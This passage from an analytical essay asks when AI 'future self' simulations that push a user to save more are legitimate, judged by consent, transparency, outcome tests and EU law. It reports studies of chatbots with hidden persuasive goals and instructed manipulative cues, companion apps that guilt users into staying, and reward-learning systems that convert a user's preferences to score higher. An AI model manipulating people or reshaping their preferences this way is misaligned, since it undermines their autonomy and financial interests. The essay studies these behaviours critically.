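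So "We earn 0.5% a year on your savings" may have less effect on Ana than "We have instructed this character to get you to save more with us". This is a guess based on two experiments with different products, chatbots and notices, but it would be cheap to test.

### What it means when influence survives disclosure

Suppose Ana reads all four notices and still raises her contribution to €250. She may have had good reasons to save more, which the notices gave her no cause to reconsider. Or she may have skimmed the notices, or understood them and been swayed anyway. The company would see the same €250 in each case.

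The experiments on AI labels provide some support for the first interpretation. In Gallegos and colleagues' unlabelled group, only 31% thought an AI had written the message, so many of the people who saw the label must have learned something they wouldn't have guessed. Yet they were persuaded just as much as the unlabelled group. A sound argument about student athletes is still sound when a machine wrote it. This defence doesn't apply to the older woman's memories, because nobody lived through them.

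The book experiment gives more reason to worry. After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let them choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, equally among people who had seen the warning and the labels and those who hadn't. If people had already learned everything that mattered to them from the labels, fewer of them should have changed their minds after the explanation. Still, most people who had kept their book kept it again, so they apparently didn't mind, or didn't mind enough to swap it for a dollar.

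A drop in persuasion doesn't prove that a disclosure protects people. The participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment may have been correcting for a one-sided case, or they may have dismissed good evidence because they disliked its source. The experiment measured how far their opinions moved, not whether they ended up better informed. By that measure, a warning would count as a success even if it frightened Ana out of saving money she will badly need.

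### Responding to a speaker one knows is artificial

Marchegiani (2024), in *Undisclosed Conversational AIs*, argues that chatbots threaten users' autonomy when users aren't told what they are talking to. An AI label would solve that problem, but it might not solve the one she raises in a 2025 article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*. As Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, she argues that conversations with chatbots are likely to make people falsely believe that the chatbots have some human attributes. People may then follow social rules that make no sense with a machine, and so act in ways that don't reflect what they intend.

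For example, Ana may know that the older woman is software and still believe that it cares about her. The label gives her no new information and does not correct that belief. She might then feel that she owes the woman an explanation for leaving the slider at €100.

Freire and colleagues add that people may respond to a speaker as if it had a mind even when they know it is a computer. This is a slightly different worry, since someone can respond that way without believing anything false, much as people cry at films. Marchegiani's argument, at least in this form, depends on false beliefs, so it wouldn't cover such a person.

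Knowing what they are dealing with may let people discount what they hear, or leave. They seem able to discount some of it, since full disclosure halved the chatbot's effect on British adults. But the chatbot still moved them by 6.3 points, and it was a text chatbot citing facts, without the user's own face or voice. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to matter more when AI messages sound more human and personal. However, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* mentions an experiment in which messages matched to the reader's personality lost little of their persuasiveness when people knew an AI had written them.

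There is less evidence about leaving. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to complete two rounds of conversation. After that, people who had read the full disclosure stayed slightly longer than the unlabelled group, perhaps to argue. Leaving also depends on the design. Freire and colleagues describe research that found companion apps using manipulative messages to keep users talking after they had said they wanted to go. One app didn't use them, so they aren't inevitable. Ana's freedom to leave would protect her less if her simulated older self replied, "Already? I've waited 35 years to talk to you."

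The main danger may be that Ana treats the woman as someone who knows how things turned out, rather than that she believes the woman has feelings. Freire and colleagues report that people who thought ChatGPT was more knowledgeable and better at reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more feelings were slightly less likely to. These findings are only correlations, but they suggest that Ana's beliefs about what the woman knows matter most. A notice that the company made up the woman's life would correct those beliefs directly. Calling her "your future self" works against the notice, and some philosophers have criticised the term "digital twin" for similar reasons.

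### What the law requires companies to disclose

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain, companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people, such as chatbots, must make sure users know they are interacting with an AI. The article doesn't prescribe a design, and the line at the top of Ana's screen would probably satisfy it. It doesn't require the company to tell her that the life is invented, how the conversation might affect her or what the company earns. Other rules may well oblige a pension company to state its fees, but a fee in a contract doesn't tell Ana why the simulation encourages her to save.

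Gallegos and colleagues point to two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act, which also proposed labels for AI-generated content. Their results suggest that such labels would do little to reduce persuasion, though people might still want to know what they are reading.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising offers a better model. It requires political adverts to be labelled as political and to carry the sponsor's name. An advertiser that uses personal data to choose who sees an advert must also explain its main criteria and the reasoning behind them. The regulation doesn't cover chatbots, but a similar rule for Ana's app might produce a notice like this: "A pension company runs this conversation. It used your answers about your sister and the sea to write a story that encourages you to save more,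 and it earns a fee if you do."

Companies have little reason to volunteer such a notice. In the British experiment, people who saw the full disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. A company could also write a misleading notice, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. In Ana's case, an auditor would need to see the instructions given to the language model and the results of the company's tests on different life stories. Even an accurate notice might lose its effect after Ana had seen it every month for a year.

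## Outcomes as the test of legitimate influence

Suppose Ana never reads a notice about the app and never properly agrees to a sales pitch, but at 65 she has a comfortable pension and is glad of it. Under the outcome test, the company's influence was legitimate because it left her better off. People often reason this way about those close to them. Someone whose brother tricked them into seeing a doctor just in time will probably forgive him. But "better off" can mean several things, and under some of those meanings the company has a good deal of control over whether Ana counts as better off.

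### Three meanings of "better off"

By an objective standard, Ana is better off if she has more of what is good for people, such as health and security, whatever she thinks about it. By the standard of her earlier preferences, she is better off if she gets more of what she wanted before the conversation. By the standard of later endorsement, she is better off if she looks back and approves.

Suppose the app talked her out of the master's degree, which she had wanted more than a bigger pension. By 65 she has paid in €63,000 more than she otherwise would have, and she is pleased. Her later endorsement counts in the app's favour, but her earlier preferences count against it. The objective standard could support either conclusion, since the degree might have earned her more than €63,000.

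An objective standard lets someone else overrule Ana about her own life. Her earlier preferences may rest on ignorance, for instance if she didn't know how small her state pension would be. The app itself may have produced her later approval.

Thaler and Sunstein wrote that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, admits that this is ambiguous, partly because the judgement could come before or after the nudge. He thinks the aim is people's welfare, and that their own judgement is a good but imperfect way of checking it. He accepts that this is mildly paternalistic, but thinks the paternalism mostly concerns means, as when a satnav suggests a better route to a destination the driver has chosen.

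Sunstein distinguishes three kinds of case. In the easiest, people have clear preferences beforehand and the nudge helps them get what they want. Edna, a professor, thinks joining her university's retirement plan is a terrific idea but has never got round to it. She is very glad when the university starts enrolling staff automatically.

Other people have a self-control problem and know it. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started, and can't stop. When the government puts pictures of diseased smokers on cigarette packets, he quits and is glad he did. Ana would be in Ted's position if she had decided with her sister in January to save more and had asked the app to hold her to that decision in June.

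To find out how common such problems are, Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said they did. This is weaker support than it looks, because he began the question by telling them that many people believe they have such an issue, and most of those who agreed only "somewhat" agreed. Knowing that someone thinks they eat too much also doesn't tell a pension company how much that person wants to save.

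In the remaining cases, the nudge creates or changes the preference. Mary's health insurer enrols her in a cheap plan with limited cover, and she likes it and does not want to switch. If it had enrolled her in an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have been just as content to stay. Whichever plan she gets, she is better off as judged by herself.

### Grateful either way

Ana may be like Mary. She has never thought hard about whether €100 a month is enough, so she has no firm preference for the app to satisfy or frustrate. After meeting the woman with the house by the sea, she saves €250 a month, and five years later she is grateful.

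In another version of the case, a travel company reaches Ana first. Its simulation of her older self has the same face and voice, but describes the trips she took in her thirties and says she is thankful she didn't lock the money away until her knees were too bad for travel. Ana leaves her pension contribution at €100 a month and spends the other €150 on travel. Five years later she is grateful for that choice too, and thinks people who save every spare euro are missing out on life.

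Both companies pass the test of later endorsement, because she would sincerely praise either one. We can't use her earlier preferences to choose between them, because none were firm enough.

Sunstein accepts that his criterion gives no single answer in cases like this, but argues that it still rules some things out. If Ana came to resent the €250, the pension app would fail the test. That limits what the company can do, but by repeatedly showing Ana her simulated older self, it can influence whether she resents the saving as well as how much she saves. Sunstein himself recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

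A company could test whether its customers' gratitude is evidence that they chose well by showing half of them, chosen at random, a future self who saved and the other half one who spent. If 90% of both groups were glad a year later, their gladness would be almost no evidence of which choice was better. If 90% of the saving group and only 50% of the spending group were glad, the difference would be better evidence, although one story might have been better written.

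For the hard cases, Sunstein suggests either studying people's welfare directly or finding out what informed people choose when they have to make an active choice. Studying welfare would mean comparing how the lives of savers and spenders go, which takes decades and raises again the question of what counts as going well. Testing active choices is more practical, because the company could show some users the figures for both options, with no avatar and no preset amount, and ask them to pick. If people in Ana's position typically picked €150, the company would need to justify an app that got them to choose €250. But €150 would only be an average, and Ana might have good reasons to choose differently.

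In *Autonomy and Manipulation*, a paper about advertising, Aylsworth considers both whether people approve of a desire and how they came to have it. Adapting the philosopher John Christman's account, Aylsworth argues that a desire is a person's own if they didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted had they paid attention. They must also be able to think about that process minimally rationally, without anything inhibiting them. If a neuroscientist secretly helped someone keep a resolution to drink more tea, the influence might pass this test, provided the person would have welcomed the help.

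To apply this test to Ana, someone would have to tell her that the company tried ten life stories and kept the one that moved the slider furthest. She might laugh and say she needed the push, or she might be furious but keep the pension because it would be silly to throw away the money. She could be grateful for the money in either case, so Aylsworth's question is a better one to ask. But it still has the original problem. Aylsworth discusses Richard Lippke's worry that advertising sells people a whole way of life, which then leads them to approve of the particular desires that go with it. If Ana had talked to her contented older self every month for ten years, she might approve of the process for the same reason.

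### Whose judgement counts

Derek Parfit's work makes it harder to assume that the older Ana's judgment should be final. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, such as lasting memories, intentions and character traits. These connections weaken over the decades, so Ana at 30 may have less in common with herself at 65 than with some of her friends.

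Parfit thought it could be rational to care less about a future self to whom one is only weakly connected. He also thought that great imprudence might be morally wrong, because it resembles harming someone else. By this reasoning, the younger Ana has some licence to spend, but she might wrong the older Ana if she is very imprudent.

He also imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit a large estate and intends to give the land to the peasants. Knowing that his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her to, and in middle age he does. If she gave in, the older man's delight would hardly show that she had served the young man well. Similarly, a 65-year-old's satisfaction with her savings doesn't automatically show that saving was right for the 30-year-old who wanted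 something else.

The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices that change the person who makes them. In her best-known example, someone can become a vampire. Their friends already have, and all say it is wonderful and that they would never go back. But becoming a vampire changes what a person enjoys, so the friends' reports don't settle whether someone who is still human has reason to join them. Nor can the human find out in advance what it is like. Paul thinks having a child is a real choice of this kind. Saving another €150 a month is much less dramatic, but a new career might change what Ana values. If it did, she would judge the decision by different values depending on which option she had chosen.

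If Ruth Chang is right that neither option is better in a hard choice, the outcome test may not show any harm from influencing that choice. Suppose Ana can't decide between the degree and the pension. If they were equally good, improving the pension by, say, €10 a month should settle the matter. It probably wouldn't, so they aren't equal either. Chang calls such options "on a par". If the degree and the pension are on a par, the app didn't make Ana worse off by leading her to choose the pension. She could still complain, on grounds other than outcomes, that the company had made a commitment for her that was hers to make.

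Asking the simulated older Ana how she feels does not solve these problems, because her answer is not evidence of how the real Ana would feel. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the real Ana would be satisfied at 65 if she saved more. The avatar reports satisfaction whether or not the real Ana would feel it, so after hearing the report, Ana should still put the chance at 60%. The report would be evidence only if the avatar expressed satisfaction more often in lives that will turn out well, and nobody can predict lives accurately enough for that. A working digital life model could do better, but it might forecast that Ana would be satisfied on either path.

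### Systems that can change how people rate them

The same problem arises in mathematical form when developers train an AI system on people's reactions. Training usually treats a person's preferences as fixed, so the system only has to satisfy them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what happens when the system can change the preferences it is scored by.

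In their simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he hates them, and rates each showing at −100. One showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further showing at +100. Write *a* for what the system does at each step and θ for Bob's state of mind at the time, which covers his beliefs and emotions as well as his preferences. If his rating at each moment counts, the system's total over three steps is:

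R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + R(a₃; θ₃)

The table compares this with letting Bob's first or final state of mind judge all three steps. Leaving him alone scores 0.

| Who does the rating | Showing conspiracy theories three times | Leaving Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 |

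A system that maximises either Bob's ratings at each step or his final ratings will convert him. His final ratings are the mathematical equivalent of later endorsement. If Ana's company trained its avatar on customers' satisfaction a year later, the avatar could score highly by making them either well off or easily pleased.

Using Bob's first ratings protects him here, but it gives bad results in other cases. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would hate the life once he was living it. Also, if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one even if he later began to have doubts.

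The numbers also don't measure whether a change was an improvement. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems desirable. If the system were showing Bob opera, which he hated at first and then came to love, the table would be identical, but many people would think he had benefited.

Judging the system over a longer period doesn't reliably help. In Bob's case, conversion only benefits the system from the third showing onwards, so a system that planned only two steps ahead would gain nothing by it. Clickbait, by contrast, gets clicks now but loses the user's trust later, so only a short-sighted system would choose it. An avatar scored on tonight's slider might frighten Ana, and one scored over ten years would have time to change what she wants from life.

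Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose ratings should count, and find that each either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be very useful. Under the most cautious one, a system is acceptable only if every version of the person it could bring about would rate the outcome at least as highly as that of doing nothing, so the system would have to leave Bob alone.

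The rule would be less restrictive for Ana. It would forbid raising her contribution to €250 if the traveller she might have become would object. It would allow moving her existing €100 into a similar but cheaper fund, because the saver and the traveller would both prefer lower fees. But the rule would also block a good teacher whose pupil starts out hating the subject, if the pupil at first judged the lessons not worth it.

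### The European ban on harmful manipulation

European law contains an outcome test of its own. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems, and the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, gives 2 February 2025 as the date the ban took effect. Enforcement of it started on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which date from February 2025 and aren't binding, divide the ban into four conditions:

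- someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it
- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- these techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have
- this causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to

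All four must hold, with a plausible causal link from the technique to the harm. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Ana's app might well meet the first three conditions. The guidelines count misleading information as a deceptive technique, and say that tailoring messages to someone's personal data can be manipulative. They also say an informed decision requires knowing the available options and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. Nobody at the company needs to have intended any of this, because the ban also covers techniques a system learned in training.

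A case against the app would probably fail on the condition about harm. Under the guidelines, financial harm counts, and regulators should consider how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, whether it builds up over time, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the effect on each individual must also be "material and significant".

In one of their examples, which is close to Ana's case, a chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The European Commission places it outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefit to users' health outweighs it. It also notes that the chatbot has no hidden aim beyond promoting healthy habits. This reasoning mostly applies the objective standard, and a pension company could argue in the same way that Ana feels the loss of €150 a month now but will be more secure when she is old. The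 company's fee would make it harder to believe that it had no other aim.

Under the guidelines, a language-learning app that uses subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if it is open about them and users freely agree. Consent is also central to the Act's newest ban. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI-generated sexual and intimate content made without the consent of the person shown, as well as child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

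In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) doubts that the Act's ban on manipulation will do much about chatbots, especially those that offer therapy. The damage may come from weeks or years of conversations, each of which looks harmless. Krook discusses a Belgian man who killed himself after talking to a chatbot called Eliza for six weeks. His widow blamed the chatbot, but he was already in despair, so it would be difficult to prove that the conversations caused his death. Krook also thinks it would be hard to show that the system manipulated him on purpose.

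The guidelines address part of this by allowing for harm that accumulates and by treating a distorting effect as enough, even without any intention to distort. Krook's analysis also relies in places on a 2023 draft of the Act. But his point about causation still holds, and it is stronger for Ana than for the Belgian man because her conversation and its consequences are 35 years apart.

### Versions of the pension app that the ban would miss

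The ban would almost certainly not cover the original app. Ana has more money in her own pension, which is hard to call a harm. If the harm was that she didn't take the master's degree, a regulator would have to show that she would otherwise have taken it and that it would have made her life significantly better. The ban probably wouldn't cover the travel company's version either. Ana may be short of money at 65, but she enjoyed the trips, and many other decisions will have affected her finances by then.

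A version that steers her into an expensive fund is a more borderline case. Suppose that fund charges 0.5% a year and a similar one charges 0.1%. On contributions of €250 a month, ignoring investment growth, the difference adds up to about €7,350 over 35 years. A million customers would lose €7.35 billion between them. But a regulator who had to find significant harm to each individual would find an average loss of €210 a year, and might reasonably decide that this wasn't enough.

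The ban should cover a version of the app that sold Ana a fraudulent investment, since the guidelines list a chatbot offering fraudulent products as an example of financial harm. It could also cover one that persuaded her to pay in money she needed for rent. If the app used her fear of poverty after she lost her job, another ban, Article 5(1)(b), might apply. It covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation, which can include temporary unemployment. Under that ban, a regulator wouldn't have to prove that the app had impaired her ability to make an informed decision, but would still have to show significant harm.

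Consumer law is a bigger threat to the company because it has no such threshold. According to the guidelines, EU rules on unfair commercial practices cover conduct likely to make an average consumer take a decision about a purchase that they wouldn't otherwise have taken. Even accurate information can break these rules if it is presented misleadingly. A regulator could therefore object to the invented memories, or to the failure to mention the fee, without determining whether Ana will be happy at 65.

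The Commission proposed replacing these rules on 11 November 2026. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would turn the existing directive into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty fairly specific obligations. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, report that it would regulate addictive design and prohibit dark patterns, which are interface designs that trick or pressure users. Sibony and colleagues leave open how well the proposal would protect people dealing with AI agents. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the proposal, and could change it considerably.

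## The three tests applied to the same cases

Each test handles some cases badly. Changing the pension app one feature at a time makes it easier to see which cases, and why.

In the starting version, Ana looks for the app herself. Before the conversation she reads all four notices, which cover the AI speaker, the invented life stories, the method and the company's fee. She then meets four older selves. Two saved more and two took the master's degree instead, and in each pair one is happy and one is disappointed. Each of the other pension versions changes one thing. For simplicity, we assume that in every version Ana ends up paying €250 a month and is glad of it at 65.

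| Version | Consent test | Transparency test | Outcome test | Feature behind the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana asks for the tool and sees good and bad futures | Passes | Passes | Passes | None |
| Her pension fund sends her the same simulation unasked | Fails | Passes | Passes | Nobody asked her |
| She agrees and reads the notices, but only the fee-earning option has a future self | Doubtful | Doubtful | Passes, unless she had wanted the degree more | The missing future |
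| When she cancels her subscription, the simulation says it regrets this | Fails | Passes | Passes | Invented regret, aimed at a decision she has already made |
| An insurer shows a smoker a sick future self without asking, and he quits and is grateful | Fails | Passes, if the insurer says who it is and that the illness is simulated | Passes | A large benefit from something he never agreed to |

The outcome column barely changes because Ana is equally grateful in every case. Her gratitude alone can't be used to distinguish the company that asked her from the one that didn't.

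### Where the tests disagree

Even the starting version can fail the outcome test through bad luck. If Ana loses her job at 41 and can't withdraw money from her pension, she may be worse off than if she had kept the extra €150 a month in the bank, although nobody treated her badly. It seems fairer to judge the app by how its users could expect to do when they made their decision, but nobody can estimate that well for an individual life.

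When the pension fund sends the simulation unasked, it already has Ana's photograph from an identity check and recordings of her phone calls, so it can simulate her older self without her help. She opens an email and her aged face starts talking. The fund has hidden nothing, so it passes the transparency test, but she might reasonably object that she never wanted to see herself at 65, or that the fund had no right to copy her voice. The fund could avoid most of these objections by first inviting her to try the simulation. The Mexican pension savers also got messages they hadn't asked for, but they had to take a selfie before they saw an aged face.

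The missing future is harder to judge. All four notices are accurate, but they don't mention that the app could just as easily have simulated a future with the degree. On a lenient reading, Ana agreed to meet whichever older self the company chose. A strict reading is that she can't have agreed to a selection she didn't know about, and can't see how the influence works without knowing what the company left out. So the disagreement is mostly between lenient and strict readings of the same test. Adding the sentence "We can also show you a life with the master's degree, but we earn nothing from it" to the screen would help a lot, and Ana would presumably ask to see that life.

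In the subscription version, the app costs €5 a month. When Ana tries to cancel, the older woman says she has always regretted that evening because it was when she stopped planning ahead. Ana feels bad and stays. Real companion apps do something similar. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers collected 1,200 replies from six apps by having a GPT model play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressed the user with questions, or carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. Because software played the user, the replies show what the apps do but not how people react.

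Ana knows that the woman is software, that her life is invented and who gets the €5, so the app passes the transparency test even though it is openly guilt-tripping her. The consent test works better here, because cancelling withdrew whatever permission Ana had given. A plain "Are you sure?" would be fine, since it doesn't use an emotion that nobody feels to reopen her decision. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the EU ban on manipulative AI can cover techniques that people notice but can't resist, so openness wouldn't be a complete defence. But €5 a month is far below the significant harm that the ban requires.

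### The grateful smoker

The insurer's case divides people most because the benefit is so large. The user has stopped smoking, is healthier, and thanks the company, so it seems pedantic to object that he never ticked a consent box.

*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) holds that a desirable goal doesn't remove the ethical problem if the influence bypasses reasoning or consent. Someone who cares only about outcomes will ask what the problem is, since the smoker has no complaint. One answer is that he was grateful only after the insurer sent the picture, and that it sent pictures to other people too. Suppose it sent 10,000 and 200 people quit as a result. Looking only at one grateful smoker leaves out the other 9,800, who saw themselves dying and kept smoking. Some of them will have been upset for nothing.

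That doesn't settle it, because 200 people quitting could easily outweigh 9,800 unpleasant mornings. Asking first would also reduce the number who quit. In the Mexican trial, 28% of those invited took a selfie. If 28% of the smokers agreed to see the picture and it worked equally well on them, 56 people would quit instead of 200. The real loss would probably be smaller, since people who say yes are likely to be readier to quit, but a defender of the consent test has to accept that some people will go on smoking because the insurer asked. I think the better defence is that smokers are entitled to decide whether to take that chance with their own peace of mind, and an insurer isn't a neutral judge of whether they should.

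The insurer's purpose matters too. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that nudges someone to stand up. The nudge may support the person's interests if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative manipulation if its main purpose is to meet an insurer's behavioural requirement. The paper adds that current frameworks can't reliably be used to distinguish the two cases. Suppose the smoker's insurer also recorded who closed the picture early and used this to set premiums. The smoker would still see the same picture, quit and be grateful, but the insurer would fail the transparency test unless it had told him.

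### Manipulative conduct and its effects

If manipulative conduct reliably had large effects, it wouldn't matter much whether regulators tested the conduct or the result. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind experiments that measured the two separately. The experiments used Gemini 3 Pro and involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

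In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. About a third of participants read cards that favoured one option and did not talk to a chatbot. Another third talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal of promoting one option but was told not to deceive anyone or make things up. The rest talked to a chatbot that also had a hidden goal but was told to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency.

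The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Result | One-sided cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: preference became much stronger | 16.8% | 41.7% | 49.1% |
| Finance: switched to the promoted fund | 35.2% | 62.3% | 65.1% |
| Finance: staked bonus money | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| Health: preference became much stronger | 57.7% | 50.0% | 58.7% |
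| Health: switched to the promoted supplement | 46.3% | 40.7% | 55.1% |
| Health: gave up bonus money for a trial | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference from the cards. For strengthening a preference, the chatbot told to manipulate had an odds ratio of 4.76 in finance but only 1.04 in health. The other chatbot had 3.53 in finance and 0.73 in health, so it did worse than the cards in health.

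In finance, both chatbots beat the cards on all three measures, but the instructions to manipulate made a significant difference only to how many people strengthened their preference. In health, those instructions got more people to switch supplements but had no clear effect on spending. The health results may reflect the comparison as much as the chatbots, because the health cards were written as customer reviews and were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, perhaps because of its safety training.

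The team counted manipulative cues only in the experiments on public policy. The chatbot told to manipulate used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other chatbot. Yet the two had almost the same effect. After talking to them, 56.2% and 55.1% of people, respectively, strengthened their existing view, compared with 46.8% with the cards.

People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting.

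### What this means for using one test alone

A regulator that approved only chatbots with few manipulative cues would have approved one chatbot and rejected another that changed people's minds about as much. The one-sided pension app could pass this check too. It could leave out the degree, which isn't one of the eight cues, without frightening Ana, rushing her or promising her anything.

But this is an argument against counting cues, not against the transparency test. Both chatbots had a goal hidden from the people they were talking to, so both would fail a test based on whose aim the influence serves. A process test therefore has to cover the operator's instructions as well as the words on the screen.

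Counting cues is also hard. The team used another language model to do it, which was 94.8% accurate against experts' labels on clear examples but only 57.3% accurate against ordinary people's labels on difficult ones. Experts agreed with the model slightly more often than with ordinary people. If a company disputed a verdict about one sentence from Ana's older self, there is a reasonable chance that someone else would agree with the company.

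An outcome test alone has the opposite problem, because it misses attempts at manipulation that fail. In the health experiments, the chatbot instructed to manipulate people persuaded hardly any more of them to spend their bonus. Akbulut and colleagues treat such an attempt as harmful in itself, because it shows no respect for a person's ability to deliberate. By that reasoning, the company's use of the older woman's regret about the cancelled subscription is harmful even if the guilt puts Ana off and she leaves anyway.

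The study measures whether people moved in the direction the chatbot pushed them, not whether they ended up better or worse off. Someone who moved into the steady fund may have made a good decision, so to apply the outcome test, researchers would also have to know which fund suited each person. The finance figures are evidence that a chatbot with a hidden goal can shift financial choices a long way in one short conversation, which is a risk to Ana if the goal is to earn a fee.

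A company also can't test its app in one country and assume the results hold elsewhere. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded significantly differently from those in Britain or the United States. All the conversations were in text, so the study didn't measure the effect of adding a familiar face and voice.

### Proposals that combine the tests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence as an open question. Some people have proposed requiring an influence to pass several tests at once.

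The Living Library reproduces part of a column in which Richard Thaler gives three principles for nudges. They should be transparent and never misleading, opting out should be as easy as possible, and there should be good reason to think that the encouraged behaviour will improve people's welfare. These principles cover transparency and outcomes, but they require an easy way to opt out instead of consent. The insurer's picture would pass if it came with a clear label and a button to close it. Opting out works well for a default pension contribution, since Ana can undo the default before she loses much. It works less well for a picture of the smoker's own face, because he has already seen himself ill by the time he closes it.

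Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* describes five conditions that the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed in 2024 for digital copies of real people: consent, minimal positive value, transparency, harm mitigation and contextual integrity. These are useful for the pension fund that copies Ana's voice without asking, but less so for the one-sided app, because they only require consent to the copy. The person copied is usually not the person influenced, but Ana is both, so a company could get her permission to build a simulation of her older self and treat that as permission to persuade her. Tech Policy Press argues that such conditions also need enforceable legal rights and suitable data systems behind them, which seems right, since otherwise the company would judge its own compliance.

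*Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI system should intervene in someone's life only within limits set by consent, uncertainty, safety, reversibility and user control. It begins with an older person who has missed a dose of medicine. The person may have forgotten it or refused it, and a louder reminder makes sense only if they forgot. Similarly, Ana may have chosen her €100 a month or just never changed it, and the app could ask her which before showing her anything.

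Reversibility is a valuable addition, because none of the three tests requires it. Locked pension savings are hard to reverse, so an app that followed this proposal might delay the increase by a month or put the extra money somewhere Ana could still reach. Ding and colleagues also reject engagement and dependence as measures of success, so the subscription app could not use either to justify the regretful goodbye. But the proposal is a research agenda, and an operator could still decide for itself how much uncertainty is too much.

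An influence is acceptable under Thaler's principles only if it meets all of them, whereas the EU ban applies only when all its conditions are met, including actual or likely significant harm. All the doubtful cases in the table probably fail Thaler's principles without being banned. The European Commission is also inconsistent about which test matters most. Its guidelines allow subliminal techniques in psychological treatment only if the patient or a legal representative explicitly consents. But the stop-smoking chatbot, which also uses them, escapes the ban mainly because it does little harm. Under the ban, a smoker might therefore have to consent explicitly to these techniques in a clinic but not on his phone.

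### Four design principles for simulated future selves

Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who built the life-path avatars, make the most specific proposal. They recommend balanced presentation, clear framing as a simulation, ways for users to correct it, and support for the user's own agency. They present these four principles as based on their findings, but the findings support some better than others.

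Balanced presentation has the most direct evidence, but that evidence is weak because the life-path experiment didn't establish that meeting one avatar steers people more than meeting both. The argument for balance is strong even without the experiment, since Ana can't weigh a future that nobody shows her. When a service shows only one option, Poonsiriwong and colleagues want it to disclose this and warn users about the possible effect, which would address the pension app's omission of the degree. But an operator could still choose which options to show. Ana's app could show her one future self who saved €200 a month and another who saved €250, and earn a fee whichever she chose.

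The team recommends framing the simulation with reminders and visual cues that distinguish it from reality. Its experiment didn't compare framings, so the best evidence comes from the disclosure experiments, where revealing a chatbot's instructions had a much larger effect than an AI label. Visual cues might take little away from the experience, since realism wasn't what participants valued most. But an operator could keep "This is one possible future" on the screen throughout and still pick the future that earns it the most. The sentence would be true of almost any future, so Ana would learn little from it.

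Correction is untested. Users could flag mistakes, ask for a new story or edit the old one, which would rightly give them the last word on their own character. But Ana still can't check what the older woman says about the future. If she fixes the names of her sister's children, the story becomes more convincing, but the claim that the €250 paid for a house doesn't change. If she asks for a new story, the same instructions will produce it. The company would also learn from her edits what moves her. A stronger version would let her change the assumptions, for example by asking to see the same life with poor investment returns or a year out of work.

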